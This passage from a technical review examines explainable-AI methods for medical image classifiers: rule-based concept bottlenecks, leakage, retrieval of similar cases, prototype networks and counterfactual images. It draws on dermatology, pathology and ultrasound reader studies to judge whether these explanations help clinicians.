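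For a local explanation of one patient's result, the software lists the features it found, the rules they triggered and the weight of each rule. For a global explanation, it lists all the rules for the dataset. In skin images, the rules linked telangiectasia (small visible blood vessels), ulcers and crusts with malignancy. In blood smears, they linked a round nucleus that fills much of the cell with lymphocytes. Gao and colleagues note that both sets of links agree with clinical knowledge, which makes the rules plausible.

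For skin, they used the 48 features of SkinCon, which board-certified dermatologists annotated. They trained the model on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, to separate benign from malignant lesions. They tested it on Fitzpatrick17k and on DDI, a second collection not used in training. The table compares it with three of the six other models they tried.

| Model | Accuracy, Fitzpatrick17k | Accuracy, DDI | F1 score, DDI |
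|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with probabilities | 76.4% | 62.4% | 57.5% |
| Bottleneck with uncertainty estimates | 76.5% | 64.3% | 58.8% |
| Bottleneck with binary features | 73.5% | 63.8% | 57.0% |
| Concept Rule Learner | 76.0% | 73.5% | 63.4% |

On familiar data, the rules reduced accuracy very little. Their lead over the plain binary bottleneck was also small, at 2.4 points, while each model's results varied by about three points between test rounds. The nine-point lead on DDI is more impressive, and Gao and colleagues attribute it to rules that hold across collections. But the F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms, was less than four points higher than the next best model's. The gap between accuracy and F1 suggests that the model did much better on one class than on the other. Before relying on the accuracy figure, a team should compare it with the accuracy of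 a classifier that always gives the more common label.

### Annotation and wrong features

A bottleneck needs training images labeled for every feature, and specialists have to supply most of the labels. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues recruited 14 dermatologists to mark the features of melanomas and moles in 3,611 images. One annotated all the images, and the others annotated 200 to 300 lesions each.

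Even then, the labels are partly a matter of opinion. When clinicians later explained their own diagnoses of the same lesions, the features they chose overlapped by only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as their overlap with the AI (0.27). One annotator had chosen "melanoma simulator" for most of the moles. The AI learned to give this as its most common reason for calling a lesion a mole, and many of the clinicians who later used the AI disagreed. A team should test its feature list on a few dozen images and drop or redefine any feature that specialists don't apply consistently.

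The feature predictor also makes mistakes. The Concept Rule Learner's predictor got 92.8% of the SkinCon labels right, but its F1 score was only 52.4%, probably because most features are absent from most images, so guessing "absent" is usually correct. The predictor in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) was 81.4% accurate across 11 features. If its errors were independent, it would get all three features in a three-condition rule right only 54% of the time.

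These errors don't always change the final diagnosis. If the predictor misses the irregular network in the invented lesion, the veil and the ruler mark still satisfy the rule, so the label remains melanoma but the stated reason is wrong. *ReCAP* (2026) concludes from its experiments that a correct diagnosis doesn't imply a reliable explanation, and recommends testing the two separately.

Correcting the features can improve the diagnosis. In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extracted logical rules from skin annotations and used them to train a language model that writes out its reasons. When they corrected the wrong features in 73 misdiagnosed test cases, about two per case, overall accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%. An ordinary bottleneck needed more than six corrections per case for a smaller gain. Dermatologists would probably improve accuracy less, because they wouldn't have the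 dataset's labels, which supplied the corrections, or know in advance which diagnoses were wrong.

### Leakage past the named features

A bottleneck can also use information that its feature names don't describe. Suppose the feature predictor gives the veil a score of 0.80 when there is no ruler mark and 0.90 when there is one. The label predictor can learn to treat the extra 0.10 as evidence of melanoma. The interface would show "blue-white veil" both times, and the dermatologist couldn't tell that the ruler mark had affected the label.

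This is called leakage. In Espinosa Zarlenga's notation, a feature leaks information about the diagnosis Y if

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), Cᵢ is the true label of feature i and Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it. A feature's score can also leak information about other features, as when the veil's score reveals whether there is a network.

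Binary features allow much less leakage, because 0.80 and 0.90 both become 1. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that leakage is impossible by definition if the model learns the features separately from the diagnosis and then rounds them. The Concept Rule Learner rounds its features but learns them together with the diagnosis, so training could still make its "veil" detector respond to whatever helps the diagnosis, including a ruler mark.

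A team with annotated test images can check for leakage by replacing the model's feature scores with the correct feature labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes this test. If the label predictor relies on what the features mean, accuracy should stay the same or rise. If accuracy falls, the scores contained information beyond the features' meaning.

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that all leakage is bad. Feature lists are rarely complete, and in an experiment on bird photographs, models that restricted leakage lost more accuracy when the list was short. A model may therefore need some unnamed information to be accurate, and this can be harmless if correcting the features still improves its predictions. This argument is reasonable for a tool whose main purpose is accuracy, but weaker for a dermatologist who wants to know about the ruler mark, since the mark could be part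 of the unnamed information. For her, it is better to add "ruler mark" and other common artefacts to the list, because a rule can use only listed features.

### Rules and clinical scoring systems

Clinicians already combine named features by rule when they use BI-RADS or the 7-point checklist. Senior radiologists strongly prefer standard scoring systems, which is a reason to present extracted rules in the same terms. In the reader study for *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists gave BI-RADS ratings for breast ultrasound images and could revise them after seeing the AI's explanation. A shared scale lets a team see how much an explanation changes a reader's assessment.

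Chanda and colleagues built a checklist into their classifier, which labels a lesion as melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. They compare this rule to the 7-point checklist with its usual threshold of three points. They chose the rule themselves because it gave the best balance between missed melanomas and false alarms, so unlike an extracted rule, it can't reveal an unexpected combination of features. If a dermatologist saw the extracted rule "V and (N or R)" beside the checklist, she would notice that the classifier accepts a ruler mark where the checklist requires a second clinical sign.

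*An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* also uses predefined rules based on brain anatomy to summarise a network's findings as text. These rules make a report easier to read, but they describe anatomical knowledge rather than how the network reaches its decisions.

Clinicians may also object to rules themselves. Physicians who reviewed a rule-based explanation for *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* all wanted it removed. They feared that it made the system look too simple and that inexperienced staff would learn unvalidated rules from it, and one wrote "False security". The tool adjusts ventilators and doesn't read images, but the objection applies to any rule that only approximates a classifier. It applies less to the Concept Rule Learner, which computes its diagnoses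 from the rules it displays, although an inexperienced reader could still mistake a learned rule for a medical guideline.

### What naming and locating features adds for experts

Chanda and colleagues ran two studies that separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's advice. In the first, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or residents, diagnosed lesions as melanoma or mole in three phases at least two weeks apart. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and an explanation. Each clinician saw the same 14 lesions in each phase, plus one repeat. The explanation named the features the AI had detected and outlined them. The researchers used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted found that heatmaps hid the lesion.

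The second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they each read 16 images. It had no phase without AI. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles.

| Study | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With explanation as well | Added by explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
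| First study | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 points (P = 0.34) |
| Eye-tracking study | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 points (P = 0.013) |

In the first study, nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's advice, and the explanation's contribution could easily be due to chance. The explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%, but higher confidence is a doubtful benefit when accuracy doesn't clearly improve. They also agreed with wrong AI diagnoses more often (67.9% compared with 63%), though that difference could also be due to chance. According to the study's *Reporting summary*, the participants came disproportionately from university clinics, so dermatologists in private practice might respond differently.

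The 2.8-point gain in the eye-tracking study amounts to about one more correct diagnosis per 36 images. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the result was better than before because the classifier was more accurate, the participants had fewer tasks, and the display showed only the explanation the AI was most confident about.

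Some of the gain may have had other causes. According to the preprint of the eye-tracking study, the phase with explanations always came second, so practice or a change in diligence could have contributed. Participants weren't told, however, that the images were the same. In the readings with eye-tracking data, agreement with the classifier also rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. Since the classifier was usually right, following it more often would improve accuracy even if the explanations were uninformative.

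The newer classifier also no longer derives its diagnosis from the named features shown on the screen. The classifier in the first study did, but for the eye-tracking study the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis so that they could also train on images without feature labels. The eye-tracking study is therefore better evidence for showing dermatologists named and located features than for using bottleneck models. Neither study can show whether the names or the locations helped more, because participants always saw both.

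No comparable study has tested extracted rules themselves with expert image readers. Ud Din and colleagues' review includes only one study of a rule-based method. Baskerville and colleagues' PET-CT study included a decision tree but was too small to show whether the tree improved staging.

Yang and colleagues came closest for skin images. Evaluators with dermatology training, three for one dataset and two for another, read short texts based on extracted rules and judged how likely malignancy was without seeing the images. Correct answers scored up to 2 points and wrong ones down to −2. On the first dataset, the rule-based texts averaged 1.17, compared with 0.67 for texts listing every feature. On the second, the averages were 0.94 and 0.81, a difference of two points in total over 16 ratings. The software had chosen only rules belonging to the correct diagnosis, so the texts already pointed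 to the right answer. The experiment shows that a short list of well-chosen features can convey a known diagnosis clearly, but not that a rule helps a dermatologist who is looking at the lesion and doesn't know whether the classifier is right.

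## Show similar cases and prototypes as exemplars

Unlike rules, exemplars don't depend on named features. A dermatologist sees other lesions that the classifier labels melanoma and judges for herself what they have in common. Software can generate such images, but real ones come with a known outcome, such as a biopsy result. A team can get real exemplars by searching an archive for similar images (retrieval) or by using a prototype network, which computes its diagnosis by comparing the new image with stored reference images.

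### Retrieving the nearest cases

Retrieval takes four steps:

1. Run every archive image through a neural network and save the activity of a late layer as a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding.
2. Compute the same kind of vector for the new image.
3. Measure the distance between the new vector and each saved one.
4. Show the nearest images with their confirmed diagnoses.

A common measure is the straight-line distance:

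$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) represented each image as a vector of 1,792 numbers. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two vectors but not on their lengths.

Suppose the invented lesion's vector has only three numbers, which measure the network's response to a veil, an irregular pigment network and a ruler mark. In a real vector, a single number rarely has such a clear meaning. The lesion's vector is (0.80, 0.60, 0.90). The classifier labels all five archive images below as melanoma, so they are all exemplars.

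| Archive image | Vector | Distance | Distance without the third number | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.80, 0.40, 0.90) | 0.20 | 0.20 | Melanoma |
| B | (0.50, 0.60, 0.90) | 0.30 | 0.30 | Mole |
| C | (0.80, 0.20, 0.90) | 0.40 | 0.40 | Melanoma |
| D | (0.80, 0.70, 0.40) | 0.51 | 0.10 | Mole |
| E | (0.95, 0.60, 0.10) | 0.81 | 0.15 | Mole |

The three nearest images from past patients are A, B and C, and two of them are melanomas. All three contain a ruler mark, which the dermatologist may notice. Without the third number, which represents the ruler mark, she would see D, E and A instead, only one of which is a melanoma.

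The archive images show which cases the network represents in a similar way, but they play no part in its prediction. The reader has to guess which shared feature mattered. A ruler mark in every neighbour is a good clue, but the team still has to occlude the mark and check whether the prediction changes.

### Which cases to show

Vectors used to explain a classifier should come from that classifier, as they did in Gassner and colleagues' system. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMILY, a search tool for pathologists that uses a general-purpose network instead. SMILY's results can help a pathologist reach a diagnosis, but they don't show how another classifier made its prediction.

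*A Semantically-Aware Relevance Measure for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval Evaluation* (2025) points out that developers usually judge a vector space by how often the retrieved images have the same label as the query, and proposes a graded score based on how closely the medical concepts in two images are related. Gassner and colleagues used label matching to evaluate their system. By retraining the network with a saliency map as an extra input, they raised the share of nearest images with the right diagnosis from 77% to 84%, averaged over seven types of lesion. A space that groups images by diagnosis scores well on label matching, even if it places a harmless lesion that looks almost identical to the query far away.

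For *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai, Reif and colleagues spent several months designing an interface for SMILY with three pathologists. One asked, "What else could this look like?" The pathologists wanted to see the most similar images from different diagnoses, to make sure they hadn't missed a possible diagnosis.

An interface that shows only cases with the predicted diagnosis hides this information. For the invented lesion, it would show A and C and then more distant melanomas, all of which seem to support the classifier. The dermatologist wouldn't learn that three of the five nearest lesions were moles. A safer interface shows the nearest cases unfiltered, with a count for each diagnosis, and puts the closest case from each competing diagnosis in a separate row.

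The count depends on what is in the archive, so it isn't a probability. In HAM10000, the public collection that Gassner and colleagues used, 67% of the lesions are moles and 11% are melanomas. The count also depends on how many cases the interface shows. In the table, melanomas make up two of the nearest three images but only two of the nearest five. Gassner and colleagues showed six images, and SMILY shows about 15 per page, which Cai and colleagues chose based on user feedback. More images show more of the variety but take longer to read.

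Every real exemplar is an image of another patient, and deleting the name may not conceal their identity if the image contains a tattoo, printed text or a very rare lesion. Using a public collection reduces this problem, but its patients may differ from the hospital's own. Sharing vectors instead of images isn't necessarily safe either. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of 486 medical imaging studies, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn that shared prototypes may still reveal patient information. They suggest attacking the prototypes to see whether someone could reconstruct an image or work out who was in the training data.

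### Early trials with pathologists and dermatologists

The pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study also wanted to control which kind of similarity counted, since inflammation might matter at one moment and distract them the next. SMILY therefore lets users crop a region, pick good examples from the results, or move a slider for a named feature such as fused glands. Each slider shifts the query vector in a direction learned from labelled images, and about 20 labels were enough to learn a usable direction.

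Twelve pathologists then read difficult prostate images with SMILY and with an ordinary list of similar images. On a seven-point scale, they rated the images from SMILY more useful for diagnosis (4.7 compared with 3.7), and they trusted SMILY more. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two. Both versions retrieved images, so the study measured the value of SMILY's controls, not of retrieval itself.

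Gassner and colleagues tested retrieval with one experienced dermatologist and eight residents. Each diagnosed 100 images unaided and then, after a day's break, again with the six nearest labelled images beside each one. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 85%. The readers corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 20 correct ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the new answer agreed with the majority of the retrieved labels.

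Much of the gain may have come from the labels rather than from comparing the images. A majority vote among the six labels was right 89% of the time, and seven of the nine readers did worse than the vote even though they could see the images. The study had no group that saw only the system's diagnosis, so it can't separate the two effects. A larger comparison, *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), found that showing a probability for each diagnosis worked better than showing retrieved images.

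### Networks that classify by comparison

A prototype network makes the comparison part of the classifier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the most widely used design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of birds and cars. It classifies an image as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. For the bird photographs, the grid had 7 × 7 cells.
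2. The network compares every patch vector z with every prototype pⱼ, a vector that comes from a patch of a real training image.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity score of the closest patch:

$$g_j=\max_z\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

4. It multiplies the scores by a weight for each class, adds them up and converts the totals to probabilities with softmax.

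The small constant ε keeps the score finite when a patch matches a prototype exactly. Training moves patches closer to prototypes of their own class and away from the others. The software then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of that class, so there is a real picture to show the reader. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per class. The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for other classes, and a final training stage adjusts them.

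Suppose a prototype network for skin lesions had just three prototypes and kept its starting weights. With ε at 0.01, the invented lesion might get these scores:

| Prototype patch | Training image | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white veil | Melanoma | 0.25 | 1.57 |
| Ruler mark | Melanoma | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| Even pigment network | Mole | 0.42 | 1.19 |

The total for melanoma is 1.57 + 1.08 − 0.5 × 1.19, or about 2.05. The total for a mole is 1.19 − 0.5 × (1.57 + 1.08), or about −0.13. Softmax turns these into a melanoma probability of 0.90. The dermatologist would see the ruler mark in her photograph matched to a ruler mark beside someone else's melanoma, and would know something was wrong. If the team set that prototype's weights to zero, the probability would fall to 0.64 and the label would still be melanoma.

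A prototype network calculates its prediction from the image's similarity to learned prototypes, so the prototypes are evidence of how it reached that prediction. Retrieval can't offer this evidence, because the similar cases it finds play no part in the classifier's calculation. But a prototype network has to replace the hospital's classifier, whereas retrieval works with the existing one. Chen and colleagues found that ProtoPNet, a prototype network, was comparable in accuracy to the equivalent ordinary network.

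### When the network and the clinician see different similarities

"This looks like that" is a good explanation only if patches the network scores as similar also look alike to the reader, and patches that look alike to the reader also score as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that neither always holds. In one experiment, they added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with a high similarity score, while still naming the right species.

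The other experiment is more worrying for hospitals because nobody has to tamper with an image. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on bird photographs after heavily compressing the images of half the species as JPEG files. When they tested it on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, even though the pictures looked nearly the same to a person. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanations still showed matching parts of birds. If one hospital supplied most of the cancer cases and compressed its scans, a medical network could learn the same shortcut. A radiologist would see two similar-looking nodules and have no reason to suspect the compression.

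People's ratings support the same conclusion. In *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations with users, people's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the scores of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The ratings had no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable when rating vague qualities on a fine scale, and that HIVE hid the networks' activation values from them. These are fair criticisms of the ratings, but they don't affect the compression experiment, which used no human ratings.

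The displayed patch can also mislead, because in a deep network the vector for a patch depends partly on pixels outside it. The box on the screen may therefore leave out the pixels that produced the match.

Researchers have tried to fix these problems in several ways, many of which Le and colleagues describe:

- Proto-BagNet restricts each vector to a small area, so that the box contains everything the network used for that match.
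- Prototypical Relevance Propagation traces a similarity score back through the layers to give a more precise map than an enlarged grid.
- IAIA-BL, a network for mammograms, uses outlines drawn by experts to penalise prototypes that respond to healthy tissue.
- PIP-Net lets clinicians switch off prototypes that represent shortcuts.
- Other networks tie each prototype to a named clinical finding, so that the reader doesn't have to guess what a patch represents.

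*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of the prototypes themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training ProtoPNet on altered images made it more robust but less accurate. They don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

Most of these remedies do more to show where an image resembles a prototype than in what way it does. Outlines keep a prototype on the lesion, but it could still respond to the colour balance of one hospital's camera. Switching off a prototype helps only if a clinician can recognise the shortcut from the patch, which is easy for a ruler mark and nearly impossible for image compression. There is also little evidence that the remedies work. Le and colleagues examined 101 of their studies in detail and found 26 that explain predictions with image parts or whole cases. Only four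 of the 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful, and only one tested them in a reader study with clinicians.

### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

That reader study is *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They judged 65 images in each of three stages at least a day apart, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation. The model was a ProtoPNet that assigned each image to one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Nicolson and colleagues removed its weaker connections so that four prototypes could convey 80% of the reasoning on average, compared with 42% before.

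| Stage | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days |
| With prediction | 15.7 days |
| With prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |

The predictions clearly helped (p = 0.008). The further change with explanations was not significant (p = 0.6) and varied widely between readers. Six improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Treating the ten individual changes as a sample gives a 95% interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The explanations always came last, so practice could explain some of any improvement.

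The model's mean error was 9.4 days, so most readers would have done better by copying its estimates. To judge whether readers relied on the model sensibly, Nicolson and colleagues checked, for each estimate, whether the reader moved closer to the model's estimate after seeing it and whether the model's estimate was more accurate than the reader's initial one.

| | Model was closer to the truth | Model was not closer |
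|---|---|---|
| Reader moved towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Reader did not move towards it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

This measure doesn't need a threshold for how many days off an estimate must be to count as wrong. But it classifies the reader's behaviour without considering whether the final estimate improved. Suppose the true age is 210 days, the reader's first estimate is 190 and the model's is 240. If the reader moves to 200, their error halves, but the measure still counts this as overreliance because the model was further off than the reader. It also counts a shift of one day the same as full acceptance. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also report the weight of advice, which is how far the reader moved as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the model's.

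Adding the explanations didn't significantly change appropriate reliance (65.8% to 69.2%) or the weight of advice (0.65 to 0.71). With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. The readers became slightly more confident in their estimates, but their trust in the model didn't rise.

The readers' comments suggest why the effects varied. One reader said that seeing where the model was looking improved their trust and understanding. Another found that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". A third lost interest in the algorithm and stopped revealing its predictions, and that reader's error rose by 4.4 days. Readers who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted which readers these would be.

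The task was also unusual for these clinicians. Sonographers normally work out gestational age by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart, and they are not trained to judge it by eye. A dermatologist has far more practice at judging whether two pigmented lesions really look alike, so she might benefit more from a good match and reject a bad one more quickly.

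## Generate counter-exemplars and counterfactual images

Two real lesions usually differ in many ways, so a similar case with a different label can't show which difference mattered to the classifier. To make a counterfactual image, software changes the patient's own image as little as possible until the classifier gives a different label. The dermatologist then compares the two versions to narrow down which differences mattered.

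### The smallest change that flips the label

As the occlusion results showed, removing the veil from the invented lesion changes the label (0.90 to 0.40), while removing only the network (0.60) or only the ruler mark (0.80) does not. The closest counterfactual is therefore the same lesion without its veil. Removing both the network and the ruler mark also changes the label, but that takes two changes.

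*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) measures closeness this way, by counting the features that differ, and includes every change that ties for closest. For example, if the lesion had no irregular network, its probability would be 0.60. Removing the veil would then lower it to 0.20 and removing the ruler mark would lower it to 0.40, so either change alone would flip the label. A tool that shows only one counterfactual might show the image without the veil, and the dermatologist wouldn't learn that the label also depended on the ruler mark.

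A feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may still have influenced the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) explains that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Likewise, an image of the lesion without its veil doesn't show whether the ruler mark influenced the prediction. To pass the acceptance test on the dermatologist's requirements sheet, the interface would need to show a second image without the ruler mark, along with its probability of 0.80.

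### Writing the search as an optimisation

With three regions, a team can try every combination. With a whole image, the software has to search for a changed image x′ that balances three aims:

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x'}\ \lambda\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')+\mu\,r(x')$$

The first term is small when the classifier's output f(x′) is near the target y′. The second is the distance between x′ and the original image x, and the third penalizes unrealistic images. The weights λ and μ balance the three terms. The first two terms come from the 2017 paper. Methods for images often replace the explicit third term with a generator that can produce only realistic images.

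Suppose the target for the invented lesion is 0.40 and each removed region adds 1 to the distance. If we ignore realism, the loss is 0.25λ for the unchanged image and 1 for the image without the veil. The software would therefore return the original photograph when λ is 1 and remove the veil only when λ is above 4, which is why such methods keep raising λ until the label changes. If the team aimed for 0.10 instead, the software would remove all three regions at a large enough λ, and the result would no longer show the smallest change that flips the label.

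The distance measure determines what kind of change the software selects. Squared distances favour small changes to many features. The 2017 paper recommends adding up absolute changes instead, each divided by how much that feature usually varies, because this tends to change only a few features.

The search can also produce impossible cases. When the same paper applied a squared distance to the records of law students, race, which was coded as 0 or 1, came out as 0.3 or −0.4. Running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closest result fixed this, but images have no equivalent list of permitted pixel combinations.

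For deep networks, the closest image with a different label often looks the same to a person as the original, because tiny changes to many pixels are enough to flip the label, a weakness that attackers exploit. A dermatologist shown such a counterfactual would see two apparently identical photographs, one labelled melanoma and the other not. The pair accurately reflects the classifier's behaviour, but she can't learn anything useful from it. The 2017 paper concludes that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original, and that counterfactuals weren't yet reliable explanations for images. Most later work has tried to solve this problem with generators.

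### Shifting the code of an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder D rebuilds the image from it. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, change the code instead of the pixels:

$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z_\lambda)$$

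Here z is the code of the patient's image, λ is the step size, and the gradient shows which change to the code would raise the classifier's output fastest. A positive λ exaggerates the features that the classifier responds to, and a negative λ removes them. Because the decoder has learned to generate chest X-rays, it mostly can't produce the scattered pixel changes that would alter the prediction without being visible. The software combines the images for several values of λ into a short animation. Cohen and colleagues chose a range of λ that lowered the prediction by 30% and raised it by 5%, because the disease was easiest to see when the animation removed it.

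The size of the code is a compromise. With a large code, edits to an enlarged heart were patchy and didn't clearly change its size. A smaller code made the heart grow and shrink as intended, but if it was too small, details such as the ribs disappeared. Explanations from larger codes overlapped better with experts' outlines even though their animations looked worse, which is another reason not to choose an explanation by overlap alone.

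A counterfactual can show only features that the autoencoder can reproduce. If the decoder never learned to reproduce ruler marks, the rebuilt photograph of the hypothetical lesion will lack them even before any shift, so the dermatologist will never see them change. A team should therefore run the classifier on the rebuilt image before shifting it. A drop in the score from 0.90 to 0.80 would show that the autoencoder had lost something the classifier uses.

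Two radiologists tested Latent Shift on 240 predictions, half of them false positives. They rated their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale, once with three gradient-based maps and once with Latent Shift's animation and map. For correct predictions, confidence was 0.15 points higher with Latent Shift. For false positives, it was 0.04 points higher, which could be due to chance. A good explanation should lower confidence in false positives, and Latent Shift didn't. However, Cohen and colleagues note that some of the reference labels may have been wrong.

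### Generative adversarial networks and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. One type, the CycleGAN, translates images from one group to another, such as from pneumonia to healthy. Translation alone doesn't guarantee a counterfactual. *GANterfactual* reports that an ordinary CycleGAN rarely changed the label given by a pneumonia classifier, but that adding the classifier's output to the training objective changed the label for most images. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) applies GANs to tuberculosis and brain tumours and explains each decision by the difference between the original image and its counterfactual. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) uses a GAN whose latent space is specific to the chest X-ray classifier under study.

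According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models have become the standard because GANs are often unstable to train and a common type of autoencoder tends to produce blurry images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a counterfactual, the software adds noise to the patient's image and then removes it in many small steps, steering each step towards the target class. In the method from *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), the classifier under test steers each step. If the finished image doesn't change the label, the software gives the classifier more weight and starts again.

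In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) preserve more of the original image by starting from a partly noised version of it and penalising distance from the original. They also use a second classifier, trained to resist invisible changes, to keep the edits visible and meaningful. This probably makes the images more useful to look at, but the second classifier also influences the edits, so a team can't attribute every edit to the classifier it wants to explain.

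Other diffusion methods don't use the classifier. In classifier-free guidance, the diffusion model makes one prediction for the target class and one without any class, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. The resulting image shows what the diffusion model learned about melanoma, which may not be what the hospital's classifier uses.

That objection is weaker if the same model classifies the image and draws the counterfactual. *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that classifies an image by adding noise, reconstructing the image once for each possible diagnosis, and repeating this at many noise levels. It chooses the diagnosis that most often gives the smallest error. It can also redraw the image under a different diagnosis. The version that drew the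 counterfactuals was 91.8% accurate on skin lesions, compared with 93.1% to 95.9% for seven ordinary networks. On chest X-rays, it was 84.5% accurate, compared with 85.1% to 91.6%. Classifying one image took almost four seconds on a powerful processor. The counterfactual still isn't a direct record of the decision, because the software draws it from a single noise level and exaggerates the features of the target class.

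### Editing with the classifier alone

Every generator brings its own habits to the explanation. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. Their method needs no generator. It starts from an image that the classifier labels healthy and looks for a small edit that changes the label to diseased:

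1. Find the most similar image in a reference set that the classifier labels diseased.
2. Look up the pixels in that image that support its label. The software finds these in advance by masking parts of each reference image and rerunning the classifier.
3. Put a small rectangle on the healthy image, either at the matching position or where a clinician chooses.
4. Move the pixel values inside the rectangle step by step towards the stored values, and rerun the classifier after each step.
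5. If the label doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.
6. Smooth the edges of the edit.

A radiologist might use a counterfactual image when the classifier has missed a visible tumour on a brain scan. The edited scan shows how little would have to change for the classifier to report a tumour. The published algorithm applies smoothing after its last check, so a team should run the classifier again on the final image.

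Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin lesion images that classifiers had labelled negative. They limited how different the new image could look, with a looser limit for the lesions. Within these limits, the better version of the method succeeded on 85% of the scans and 67% of the lesions, more than either a GAN or a diffusion model. When larger changes were allowed on the skin images, the GAN and diffusion model succeeded more often than the new method, but some of their results appeared to show a different lesion. The GAN's images also resembled one another much more than the originals did, which suggests that it had learned to make the same change for every patient.

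The comparison favours a method that stops at the first small edit that works, since success depended on staying close to the original. The edits aren't neutral even though the method has no generator, because their position, shape and size depend on the settings and the nearest reference image. The method transfers a sorted list of pixel values but not their arrangement, so it is better suited to showing that a darker or brighter patch is enough to change the classification than to drawing an irregular pigment network. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

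### ABELE step by step

ABELE applies LORE's rule extraction to the latent codes of an autoencoder. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. An adversarial autoencoder compresses the image into a latent code. A discriminator, trained with the autoencoder, checks whether a code looks like that of a real image.
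2. As in LORE, a genetic algorithm creates neighbours of the original case, but here they are codes. The discriminator rejects implausible ones, the decoder turns the rest into images, and the classifier labels them.
3. A decision tree fitted to the codes and their labels gives a rule and counter-rules.
4. New codes that satisfy the rule become exemplars once decoded. Codes that satisfy a counter-rule become counter-exemplars.
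5. The software compares the original with the exemplars, pixel by pixel, to make a saliency mask.

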